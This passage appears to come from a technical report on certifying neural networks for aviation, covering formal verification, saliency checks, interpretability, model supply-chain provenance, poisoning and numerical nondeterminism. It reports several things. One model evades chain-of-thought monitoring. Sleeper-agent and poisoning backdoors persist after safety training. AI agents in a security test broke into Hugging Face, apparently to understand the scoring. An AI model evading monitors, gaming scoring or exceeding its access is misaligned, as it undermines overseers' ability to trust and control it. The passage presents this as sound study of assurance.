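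The faulty absolute-value network from the previous section, 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10, is small enough to verify by hand. Take the condition "the output equals |x|" and the range from −20 to 10. Once the verifier fixes which ReLU units are on and which are off, only simple algebra remains:

| Values of x | First unit | Second unit | Output | Equal to \|x\|? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | on | on | 2x − (x + 10) + 10 = x | yes |
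| −10 to 0 | off | on | −(x + 10) + 10 = −x | yes |
| −20 to −10 | off | off | 10 | only at −10 |

No input turns the first unit on and the second off, so these three cases cover all possibilities. Checking them proves that the network is correct at every point between −10 and 10 and reveals the error below −10.

The first realistic networks to receive this treatment came from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had computed the best advice for a great many situations and stored it in a table of about 2 gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers. They then trained 45 small networks, the 300-neuron ones described earlier, to imitate the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn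 left or right. The system advises the option with the lowest score. Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the 3/p rule, even if none had gone wrong, that would only show that fewer than two in a million such encounters go wrong.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove what these networks would do. Even networks this small have too many combinations of units on and off to check one by one. Their program, also called Reluplex, builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it searches for a solution, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repeated repairs have failed. It often had to split only about a tenth of the units, because the inequalities then settled the rest.

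They wrote ten properties and checked each on the networks it applied to:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks; no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1; counterexamples for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for 42 networks each |
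| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network checked |
| With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer in time |
| With large vertical separation, after "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | Counterexample |

Three further properties, each for a single network, also held. The counterexample in the last line confirmed a disagreement with the original table already seen in simulations, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would deal with it. The 35 counterexamples to the second property were acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the other aircraft is far away. The error was in the property, which was too strict, and people who understood collision avoidance had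 to decide that.

### Why exact verification can take forever

Katz and colleagues describe verifying even simple properties as NP-complete, though the term more exactly applies to searching for a counterexample. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, each clause offers three alternatives, such as "a or b or not c", and the solver must choose true or false for every letter so that all the clauses hold. Write true as 1 and false as 0. For this clause, build the unit

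ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

It returns 1 if all three alternatives fail and 0 if at least one holds. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all such units, so it reaches 1 only when every clause holds. Real inputs can also take values such as 0.5, so a second output sums ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over every letter x. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

A verifier that can determine whether any input makes the first output 1 and the second output 0 has solved the 3-SAT puzzle encoded in the network. Computer scientists have looked for a fast general method for 3-SAT for half a century, and most doubt that one exists for 3-SAT or for verifying networks. In the worst case, each extra unit can double the work. This limits what any tool can guarantee to finish, but most networks do not contain deliberately difficult puzzles, and verification has improved a great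 deal in practice.

### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition, on the same kinds of problem and within set time limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. In 2017, Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours per network for the first property alone. The best tools now use graphics processors to calculate upper and lower bounds on each layer's outputs, working forward through the network, and split a problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

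The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 of them with a proof and the rest with a counterexample. Some of the groups of problems show how the results depend on what the verifier has to prove:

| Network | Weights | Property | Settled by the best tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten written rules about turning advice | 186 of 186 |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | Predictions respond sensibly to changes in sensor readings | 62 of 62 |
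| Indoor object recogniser | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Label stays the same when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre | 99 of 100 |
| Classifiers for small photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label stays the same when pixels change slightly | 160 of 200 |

The proportions depend on how the organisers and contributors choose the problems. For the small photographs, they left out problems that a basic method could prove. The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, but in some of its problems only a single pixel changes. The number of weights alone is not a good measure of progress. In the indoor example, the proof covers a camera movement the width of a small dust grain, which is much less than proving that a robot will recognise a chair.

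Even these limited properties are hard to guarantee. One network in the competition, trained to make proof easier, sorts tiny photographs into ten categories and gets 83.5% of them right. For 66% of the pictures, a verifier could prove that the network's answer was right and would stay right if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. When changes of up to 8 steps were allowed, a similar network was right on only 57% of the pictures and provably stable on 35%. Ordinary networks get well over 95% of the same pictures right, so the developer gives up a good deal of accuracy for a guarantee against faint noise.

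Proof is even harder for language models. In one group of problems in the competition, verifiers check two classifiers of small photographs that use the same basic design as language models. Their makers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow, so they have at most 76,000 weights. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports checks on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. For 40% of the 50 samples at one setting, the calculation indicated that very small changes to the model's input would not change its next word. But the researchers had to double their estimated error limits to eliminate the wrong answers they had found in trials. An assessor should count this as a careful experiment rather than a proof, because the researchers chose that safety factor by trial.

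A certification authority would also have to trust the verifier. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such failures, though two researchers had built it in two months by directing an AI coding assistant. The organisers want each tool eventually to produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that trusting a result would depend less on who or what wrote the tool.

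Rounding is a further difficulty because most verifiers reason about exact numbers, while a computer rounds at every step, and two computers may round differently. Ladner and colleagues found no way to decide borderline counterexamples that would hold for every machine, so they fixed one software version and accepted differences of up to 0.0001 in the outputs. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that a proof about the trained network also holds for the inference model on the aircraft's processor.

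### A proof needs a property

Engineers could write rules for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For example, "If the intruder is close and directly ahead, never advise clear of conflict" translates into a few inequalities. Nobody can write inequalities that separate pictures of pedestrians from all other pictures, for the same reasons that nobody can finish writing the requirement itself, and more powerful verifiers will not change this.

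Researchers usually prove local robustness instead, which means that no small change to a particular labelled picture alters the network's answer. A network can be robust in this sense and still wrong, for example if it mistakes a woman pushing a bicycle for a vehicle and keeps doing so whatever faint noise is added. Proving robustness around a million labelled pictures would cover only those pictures and their very close neighbours, and the next real photograph will almost certainly differ from all of them by much more.

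One way to avoid this problem is to describe the scene with a few numbers and let another network draw the picture. The competition includes a pair of networks that work this way. The first draws the road ahead with a vehicle at a chosen distance, using four more numbers to vary the surroundings, and the second estimates the distance from the picture. People can then write down the requirement that the estimate agree with the chosen distance, and verifiers can check it. The best tools settled 20 of 21 problems of this kind, some with networks of up to 68 million weights, because only five numbers vary. The proof covers every picture the first network can draw within the limits set for those numbers. Testing is still needed to find out whether real roads look like these pictures, and the snow may be missing here too.

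### Heatmaps, and a test that many of them failed

Developers often try to explain an image network's answer with a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the parts of the picture that mattered most. The simplest method colours each pixel xᵢ according to the size of the derivative, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, which measures how much the network's score f would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. An assessor looking at the runway camera would hope to see the edges of the runway highlighted and the clouds left dark.

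Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency heatmaps depend on the network at all. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers and redrew the heatmaps. In another, they trained the network on examples with random labels. A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should look quite different after either change. Some popular methods produced nearly the same heatmaps, which Adebayo and colleagues compared to the output of edge detection, an image-processing technique that outlines objects without any training.

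*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the methods tested passed completely. It also describes a network trained on handwritten digits with random labels. The network could do no better than guess on new digits, but many of the methods still produced sensible-looking heatmaps of a zero. An assessor who saw only those heatmaps would have had no reason to suspect that the network was useless.

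Some researchers have criticised the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a later version that combines several objects in one image so that the heatmaps can differ more. Some methods that had failed the original tests passed this one. The paper also reports an object detector whose heatmaps passed the checks. A developer can therefore find a method that responds to the network's weights, and should have to show that it does before using it in a safety argument.

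Even a faithful heatmap shows only which parts of an image the network probably used, such as the runway's edges. It does not show what the network computed from them, or whether it would use them again on a wet runway at dusk. Heatmaps are better for revealing a bad reason than for confirming a good one. A single heatmap showing that the network locates the runway from a hangar beside it may be enough to make the developers re-examine their data.

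### Looking inside large models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reconstruct the steps of a model's calculation. This is difficult because individual units take part in many unrelated tasks, which also prevents requirements from being traced to individual units. They usually address this by training a second network to re-express the first network's activity as a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as a place or a grammatical role.

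In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features had influenced which others on the way to the answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas, which then promoted "Austin". The researchers checked that the graph described a cause, using a kind of test that heatmaps rarely undergo. They replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento.

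They reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only part of what the model was doing. They chose the prompts and set the standard for "satisfying" themselves. To show for certification that a network contains no unintended behaviour, developers would have to account for all of its mechanisms, and a dangerous one could easily be at work in the three-quarters of cases where the method gave no satisfying answer. One good graph may still be very useful for investigating an incident or a suspicious test result.

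Asking a language model to explain itself is easier, but the answer may not match the calculation. When the same researchers had the model add 36 and 59, the graph showed two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports that this monitoring has become less dependable, because Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and includes incriminating information less often. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. An assessor can use such text as a lead but should not accept it as a record of how the model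 reached its decision.

### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks it is a mistake to explain opaque models after the fact. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that matched the model on every input would be the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, users cannot trust it in the other 10%, and they usually can't tell which cases those are.

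Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. In her best-known example, a one-sentence rule predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program that some American courts use. The rule predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Anyone can check how the rule treats a particular defendant and object to it. Rudin recommends requiring developers of an opaque model to show first that no readable model performs as well.

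This is good advice for much of industrial machine learning, where the inputs are meaningful quantities such as temperature, age or speed. It is harder to follow for camera images, because the brightness of a single pixel means nothing alone and a short rule about pixels would not find a runway. Rudin and her colleagues have built image networks that support each answer with similar patches from training pictures, so a bird's label comes with pictures of other birds that have the same sort of head or wing. But opaque layers still determine which patches count as similar. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed that barely visible changes, such as those from image compression, could upset these comparisons.

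The original version of ACAS Xu is a 2-gigabyte table. An engineer can look up any entry and see what advice it gives, though nobody could read the whole table. Developers could keep the table where there is enough memory to store it. The runway camera has no such table, but its designers can still limit how much they leave to training. If the network only marks the corners of the runway, conventional code can calculate the aircraft's position from them, and engineers can trace every line of that code to a requirement. The same code can reject four corners that could not belong to any real runway, but it cannot detect four plausible corners in the wrong place.

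## Where data, models and software come from, and where the record is lost

So far, the manufacturer of the runway camera has trained its own network on its own pictures. Many developers instead start with a pre-trained model, which another organisation has trained for general use, and adjust it on a smaller set of their own examples, a process called fine-tuning. This saves data and computing time, but much of the network's behaviour then comes from pictures the manufacturer has never seen. An assessor has to ask several other organisations where the parts came from, and some of them cannot answer.

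### One camera, followed back through its suppliers

Suppose the manufacturer buys the runway network from a supplier. The supplier started with ConvNeXt-Base, an image classifier that Meta published on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. Meta had trained it on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million web photographs that crowd workers sorted into 1,000 categories. The supplier then fine-tuned the model on runway pictures. A hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers and answers requests over the internet, drafted the labels, and a contractor's staff corrected them.

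| Link in the chain | What an assessor needs | What people usually record | Who holds the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned runway network | Its parent, training data, settings and exact file | Training logs and file versions | The supplier |
| Hosted model that drafted the labels | The version that answered each request | A product name, sometimes a dated version | The provider |
| Corrected labels | Instructions to staff, disagreements, checks | The final label | The labelling contractor |
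| Downloaded base model | Who trained it, on what, and proof that nobody has altered the file | A name, the file, sometimes a description and a licence | Meta |
| Base model's training pictures | Sources, dates, conditions, method of selection | The dataset's name | The compilers, and the websites they copied from |
| Libraries and build tools | Exact versions and known faults | Lists of versions | The maintainers, and whoever ran the training |

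Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues point out in *TAIBOM* that different organisations often own the data, train the model and deploy the system, which makes it hard to enforce safety standards along the whole chain. The manufacturer can require the supplier by contract to hand over its training logs, and the supplier can make a similar contract with the labelling contractor. Neither has such a contract with Meta or with the people who took the photographs.

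The labels define the right answer in both training and testing, so they deserve more attention than they usually get. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong, and that the average across ten widely used test sets was at least 3.3%. A supplier whose runway labels are no better cannot use them to show that its network is wrong less than 1% of the time. If the contractor kept only the final labels, nobody can check which pictures its staff disagreed about.

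Libraries and build tools are the easiest part to trace because the software industry has long had tools for listing them, but they are still hard to fit into certification. Aviation has a standard, DO-330, for tools that do part of the developers' work. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) says the standard is meant to assure that a tool does the job as well as a person would. A training framework is such a tool, and an error in it could affect every weight in the model. But volunteers and technology companies maintain the popular frameworks for general use, and Meta chose the version used to train the base model long before the supplier could influence the choice.

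### What the public records contain

Hugging Face held nearly three million models by mid-2026. Each model's page has a field for the parent model, but *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that filling it in is optional and that nobody checks the entry. Two large studies measured how much publishers record. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) covered every model on the site in August 2025. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covered only models with more than 100 downloads, and used a program to turn each model's public page into a standard parts list.

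| Information present | All 1,922,385 models | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Parent model | 29.6% | – |
| Training datasets | 7.1% | 39.4% |
| Licence | – | 73.1% |
| Link to a research paper | – | 13.5% |
| Technical limitations | – | 16.7% |
| Safety-risk assessment | – | 9.8% |

Popular models, which a manufacturer is more likely to choose, have better records. Some models list no parent because they were trained from scratch. Part of the gap in the right-hand column may also come from the program that compiled the lists. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models and a meaningful description for only 211, although many pages include an explanation in ordinary prose of what the model is for. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's extraction method may have influenced which fields it filled.

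Studies disagree on how many models have any documentation. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found a model card, the usual descriptive page, for 67% of 1.86 million models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) puts the share without a card at over 60%. Bin Adil and Aamir quote a similar figure from a model atlas as the share with no documented parent, which agrees much better with the 29.6% in the table. Many cards also contain little information. The median card in Laufer and colleagues' count is 238 words long, and cards tend to get shorter and rely more on templates as successive developers adapt a model.

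Wrong entries are harder to count than missing ones. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models, 96% of which had at least one important field missing or incorrect. The best-known audit of datasets is the Data Provenance Initiative, in which Longpre and colleagues (2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators. Popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of the datasets, and over half of the licences they did give were wrong.

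### Licences as a test of how far information travels

Licences are useful for tracing where records get lost, although they do not show whether a runway camera works. A licence is a short label that the law gives people a reason to pass on. If it disappears between one developer and the next, a note that "all pictures were taken in daylight" will probably be lost too.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced licences along 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. For example, the page for the model ConvNeXt-Base shows a permissive licence, which allows reuse with few conditions, but its training dataset, ImageNet-1K, has no declared licence. The researchers found 243 models with ImageNet-1K listed as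 training data, and 1,709 applications that use those models.

When every link had a licence, permissive licences reached the application 95.1% of the time, but no category with stricter obligations did so more than 7% of the time. One of these stricter categories comes close to being a safety record, because its licences are written for machine learning and forbid certain uses, such as medical decisions. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence had dropped the restriction. A developer who builds on one of those applications has no sign that the model's makers ruled out any uses.

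These figures cover only models whose publishers name their training data, and Jewitt and colleagues could not tell whether such publishers are more or less careful than the rest. The figures also describe licence labels, not anyone's legal position. In the earlier audit, Jewitt and colleagues checked whether items with a permissive label included the licence text and copyright notice that such licences require. Both were present in 74.2% of the applications on GitHub, but in only 3.2% of models and 2.3% of datasets. The two sites serve overlapping groups of programmers, so a general indifference to paperwork is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Software developers have had decades to build up habits and checking tools that people who share models lack.

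A lost record can also become impossible to repair if the dataset is withdrawn. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated labelled with a permissive licence that the books' owners had never granted. A Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. Anyone auditing a model trained on Books3 now has to find out what it contained without being able to download it from its source.

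### Ancestors that leave no trace in the weights

A modern model can have more than one "parent", because developers use other models to write, rewrite or filter training examples and to judge which of two answers is better. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) built an AI system that reads papers, model pages and code and follows every declared dependency upstream. They applied it to four language models whose makers publish unusually full records. One of these, Olmo 3 Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI, had 409 traceable ancestors, counting both models and datasets, up to eight steps back.

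For each of the four, between 75% and 82% of the links led outside the developer's organisation. The researchers had first tried to trace a single model by hand, but after many hours they still had no reasonably complete list. In several cases the system found dependencies that the model's developers had not known about. For example, SmolLM3, a small language model, was trained on mathematical web pages selected by a classifier, which was itself trained on ratings produced by Meta's Llama 3. SmolLM3's page does not mention Llama. A language model checked the links, so a few may be wrong, but the true number of ancestors is probably higher because the system could find only documented links.

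Of 1,654 verified links, only 28 involved one model taking over another's weights. Another 350 involved a model or dataset that had shaped the training data. The difference matters because investigators can sometimes recognise copied weights, even after fine-tuning, but cannot detect distillation this way. In distillation, a developer trains a new network on another model's answers. The new network learns to imitate that model but starts from its own random weights, so there are no inherited weights to find.

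Merging is less thorough but also obscures descent. Developers take two models of the same shape and average them weight by weight:

w = αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂

When two parent models are merged with α = 0.6, a weight of 0.50 in one and 0.20 in the other becomes 0.38. An assessor who sees only 0.38 cannot tell what either parent contributed. Investigators who have samples from the likely parents can sometimes work out the proportions.

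Disputes about a model's origin can therefore go unresolved. Bin Adil and Aamir describe an anonymous group's July 2025 comparison of two language models, Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Statistical profiles of the models' weights had a correlation of 0.927, whereas unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's, the analysis went offline, and no neutral party could repeat it. Although that dispute concerned credit and copying, a certification authority would face the same difficulty if a supplier named the wrong parent model.

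When someone finds a fault in an ordinary software library, the maintainers announce which versions contain it, and developers check whether they use one, replace it and rerun the affected tests. Developers can't remove a bad batch of training data from a finished network in this way. They would have to retrain the network, and so would everyone who built on it, which they could do only if they knew they had used it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) summarises research showing that a very large share of the models on Hugging Face are based on a small number of basic designs, with no consistent record of their versions or of which models they were built from.

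Undisclosed shared base models also undermine a standard safety argument for redundancy. Suppose the manufacturer installs two runway networks from different suppliers, so that a wrong position reaches the autopilot only if both fail together. If each fails once in a thousand landings and the failures are independent, both will fail about once in a million. But if both suppliers fine-tuned the same base model, the two networks may misread the same wet runway. In the worst case they always fail together, once in a thousand landings. If the suppliers' data sheets omit the base model, the manufacturer cannot tell from them which figure is closer to the truth.

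Shared ancestry can also make tests less reliable. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that popular test collections often turn up in training data, sometimes after another model has rewritten them. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, appeared in their records 25 times as a test and 43 times as training material. A high score on it may partly reflect training on the same questions. An assessor who wants independent evidence for a runway network needs to know that the test pictures were not used to train any of the network's ancestors, and using new pictures is the only simple way to be sure.

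### Hosted models that change behind the same name

A downloaded model stays the same, and the manufacturer can store the file and its hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if even one weight does. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft writes in an article for the industry group SAFECode that the parts list for a closed model may contain only the vendor's name, the version and a file hash. The customer of a hosted model never receives the file to compare with that hash, and must rely on the vendor's word for the version.

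*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could keep a model's name but answer with a smaller model from the same family, or with a quantized copy, in which each weight takes fewer bits and is therefore less exact. Both cost less to run. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts to commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and to copies they ran themselves, and compared the answers statistically. At 11 of the 31 services, the answers differed from those of the weights Meta had released. This does not prove that anyone cheated, since different software settings can also shift a model's answers. Whatever the cause, an assessor could not assume that test results from Meta's published version apply to those 11 services.

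A provider can change a model's behaviour without knowing it. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that a routing fault had sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a different version of the service. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of requests for the model. The company's evaluations did not detect the decline in quality that users were complaining about.

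Partial substitution is especially hard to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that diverts only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. If the provider diverts 1%, an auditor needs about 300 requests, by the 3/p rule, for a 95% chance of receiving at least one substituted answer, and must then recognise it among 299 genuine ones. Honest services also differ slightly from one another, so a strict test would wrongly flag some of them. *API-TAIL* caps the false-alarm rate at 10%, which may be acceptable for deciding whom to question but is too high for a formal finding. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), many other methods need access to the model's inner workings, which customers of commercial services do not have.

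A hosted model that drafts runway labels affects the product, even though no sensible manufacturer would let such a model steer an aircraft. If the provider replaces the model halfway through the job, the first half of the labels may mark the runway's edge differently from the second. The supplier can reduce this risk by using a downloaded model or by having people relabel a sample from each week.

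### Faults and tampering that survive into later models

So far, most of the losses have come from carelessness, but someone could also put harmful examples into training data on purpose. The Aerospace Industries Association warned in February 2024 that aviation's guidance at the time gave no protection against this. The existing standards could help secure the software on the aircraft, but not the data or computers used to produce the model.

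In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a fault in a language model. They trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and about the same number of documents worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The fault was harmless and made the model produce gibberish in certain circumstances. It is not yet known whether so few documents would be enough for larger models or more dangerous behaviour.

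The result makes spot checks look weak. If 250 of 100 million documents are bad and an inspector reads 10,000 at random, the chance of seeing even one bad document is about 2.5%. To raise that chance to 95%, the inspector would have to read about 1.2 million documents, and would still have to recognise the bad one.

Later training does not reliably remove a planted behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave language models a hidden behaviour and then applied the usual safety training. The behaviour persisted, especially in the largest models. A supplier who fine-tunes a base model on clean pictures therefore cannot assume that this removes any behaviour planted earlier, though the experiments tested language models and not image classifiers.

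Traits can also pass from model to model through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues adjusted a model to favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to favour owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect appeared when both models came from the same base model, but generally not otherwise. An assessor reading the numbers would have found nothing wrong. It would have been more useful to know each model's parent, which publishers often do not record.

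Inspecting the finished model may not help either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can deliver a classifier with a hidden behaviour that no practical amount of testing would reveal. For certain simple kinds of network, even someone with all the weights and the training data could not tell it from one trained honestly. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, and the second does not cover every network that a manufacturer might buy. Neither shows how often trainers do this. But they rule out a general inspection method that would make a model's history irrelevant, so an authority that distrusts a model's origin cannot count on examination to clear it.

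Someone can also tamper with a model after training, on the site that hosts its files. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. This finding about motive does not establish whether any hosted model changed. A manufacturer that had recorded a file's hash before the intrusion could check in seconds whether its own copy had changed. A manufacturer that first downloaded the file afterwards would need a hash from the publisher that had never depended on Hugging Face.

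### Rules for software whose history is missing

Regulated industries have long used software that other people wrote for other purposes, and they have rules for it. In the medical standard IEC 62304, "software of unknown provenance" means generally available software that was not developed for a medical device, or older software without adequate development records. A typical example is the operating system in an infusion pump. The manufacturer must identify the item by name, maker and version. For the two stricter safety classes, it must also specify what the item has to do in the device and what hardware and software it needs, and review the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could lead to harm.

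In aviation, DO-178C requires "previously developed software" to meet the same objectives as new software at the same assurance level. This category includes commercial products and programs from earlier aircraft. If records are missing, the developer can reconstruct them, for instance by working back from the code to its design and requirements. A record of successful use can support part of the certification case if the version was stable, the conditions were similar and users reported problems reliably.

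| Question | Medical devices | Aviation | Difficulty for a pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which item is it? | Name, maker, version | A controlled version with its records | Easy for a stored file; a hosted model can change behind its name |
| What must it do here? | Requirements for this device | Requirements detailed enough for the assurance level | The base model supplies general visual features that nobody can specify |
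| What if records are missing? | Review known faults and assess the risk | Reconstruct the records or argue from service history | Nobody can work back from weights to requirements |
| What faults are known? | The supplier's list | Problem reports from earlier use | Few publishers list limitations, and users rarely report wrong answers |
| What if it changes? | Assess each new version | Analyse the effect and repeat the affected work | Fine-tuning can change every weight |

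The medical rules are easier to apply to machine learning because they allow for a missing history and focus on what the item does in the device. But they still depend on the supplier being able to list separate faults. If an operating system has a known error in handling dates, the manufacturer can check for it and avoid it. The publisher of an image classifier can report its error rate, but cannot list in advance the pictures it will get wrong.

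In aviation, the main obstacle to certifying pre-trained models is that developers can reconstruct missing records for undocumented code but not for weights. The obstacle is smaller at level D, which covers software whose failure would have minor effects, because DO-178C does not require developers at that level to trace requirements down to the code or measure structural coverage. A pre-trained model whose worst failure slightly increases the crew's workload could come much closer to meeting the rules as written than one that feeds the autopilot.

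Service history, the other route, is hard to establish even for a model with a million downloads, because download counts do not show what people used the model for or how often it was wrong. Success at sorting holiday photographs is also poor evidence that a model can find a runway in the rain. Fine-tuning weakens the evidence further. Under both sets of rules, the reused item should be identifiable inside the new product, but once the supplier has adjusted all of ConvNeXt-Base's weights, the model that other people used is no longer in the aircraft. The supplier could keep part of the original intact by freezing the early layers and training only the last few. An assessor could then confirm that the frozen weights match the file Meta published, but would still not know what any of those weights do.

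## Hardware and low-level software that cannot be fully inspected

Even if a manufacturer knew the origin of every weight in its runway network, it would still have to run the network on a chip that another company designed, usually through software libraries whose source code it cannot read. The chip and libraries can slightly change the network's outputs, produce a badly wrong output without warning, or deliver the correct output too late.

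### Why the same weights can give different answers

A computer keeps only a limited number of digits of each number, so it rounds after nearly every addition. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. In double precision, a common format with about 16 significant digits:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Near 10²⁰, neighbouring numbers in this format are 16,384 apart, so when the computer adds 0.1, it rounds the result back to 10²⁰ and the 0.1 is lost. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

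Each neuron in a network may add up thousands of products, and processors save time by dividing such sums among many cores. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. A single core working from left to right gets 1,004, rounds it to 1,000, and loses the other two fours in the same way. If two cores share the work, the first gets 1,000 and the second gets 8. Their total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The exact answer is 1,012. Neither method involves a fault, and each gives the same answer every time.

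Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) finds that language models give varying answers to identical requests because of changes in the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. When the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), it got exactly the same result each time, although people often blame the variation on cores that finish in an unpredictable order. Modern libraries mostly combine partial sums in a fixed order, but that order depends on the batch size. When a batch is too small to keep every core busy with whole sums, the library splits each sum among several cores. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so to them the answers seem to change at random.

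To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave a language model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the model always to choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), which should have made every answer identical. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The two continuations must have been almost equally likely for rounding to decide between them. The answers diverged further after that point.

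The company then rewrote the model's kernels, the small programs that carry out steps such as matrix multiplication, so that they added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The runway camera's computer can process one image at a time, so its batch size need not vary. The manufacturer is more likely to have trouble when a new chip or library version splits the sums differently from the one it tested. Some libraries choose a method while running. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, describes kernel tuning, in which the software times many versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. If two versions are about equally fast, the same computer could choose different ones on different days.

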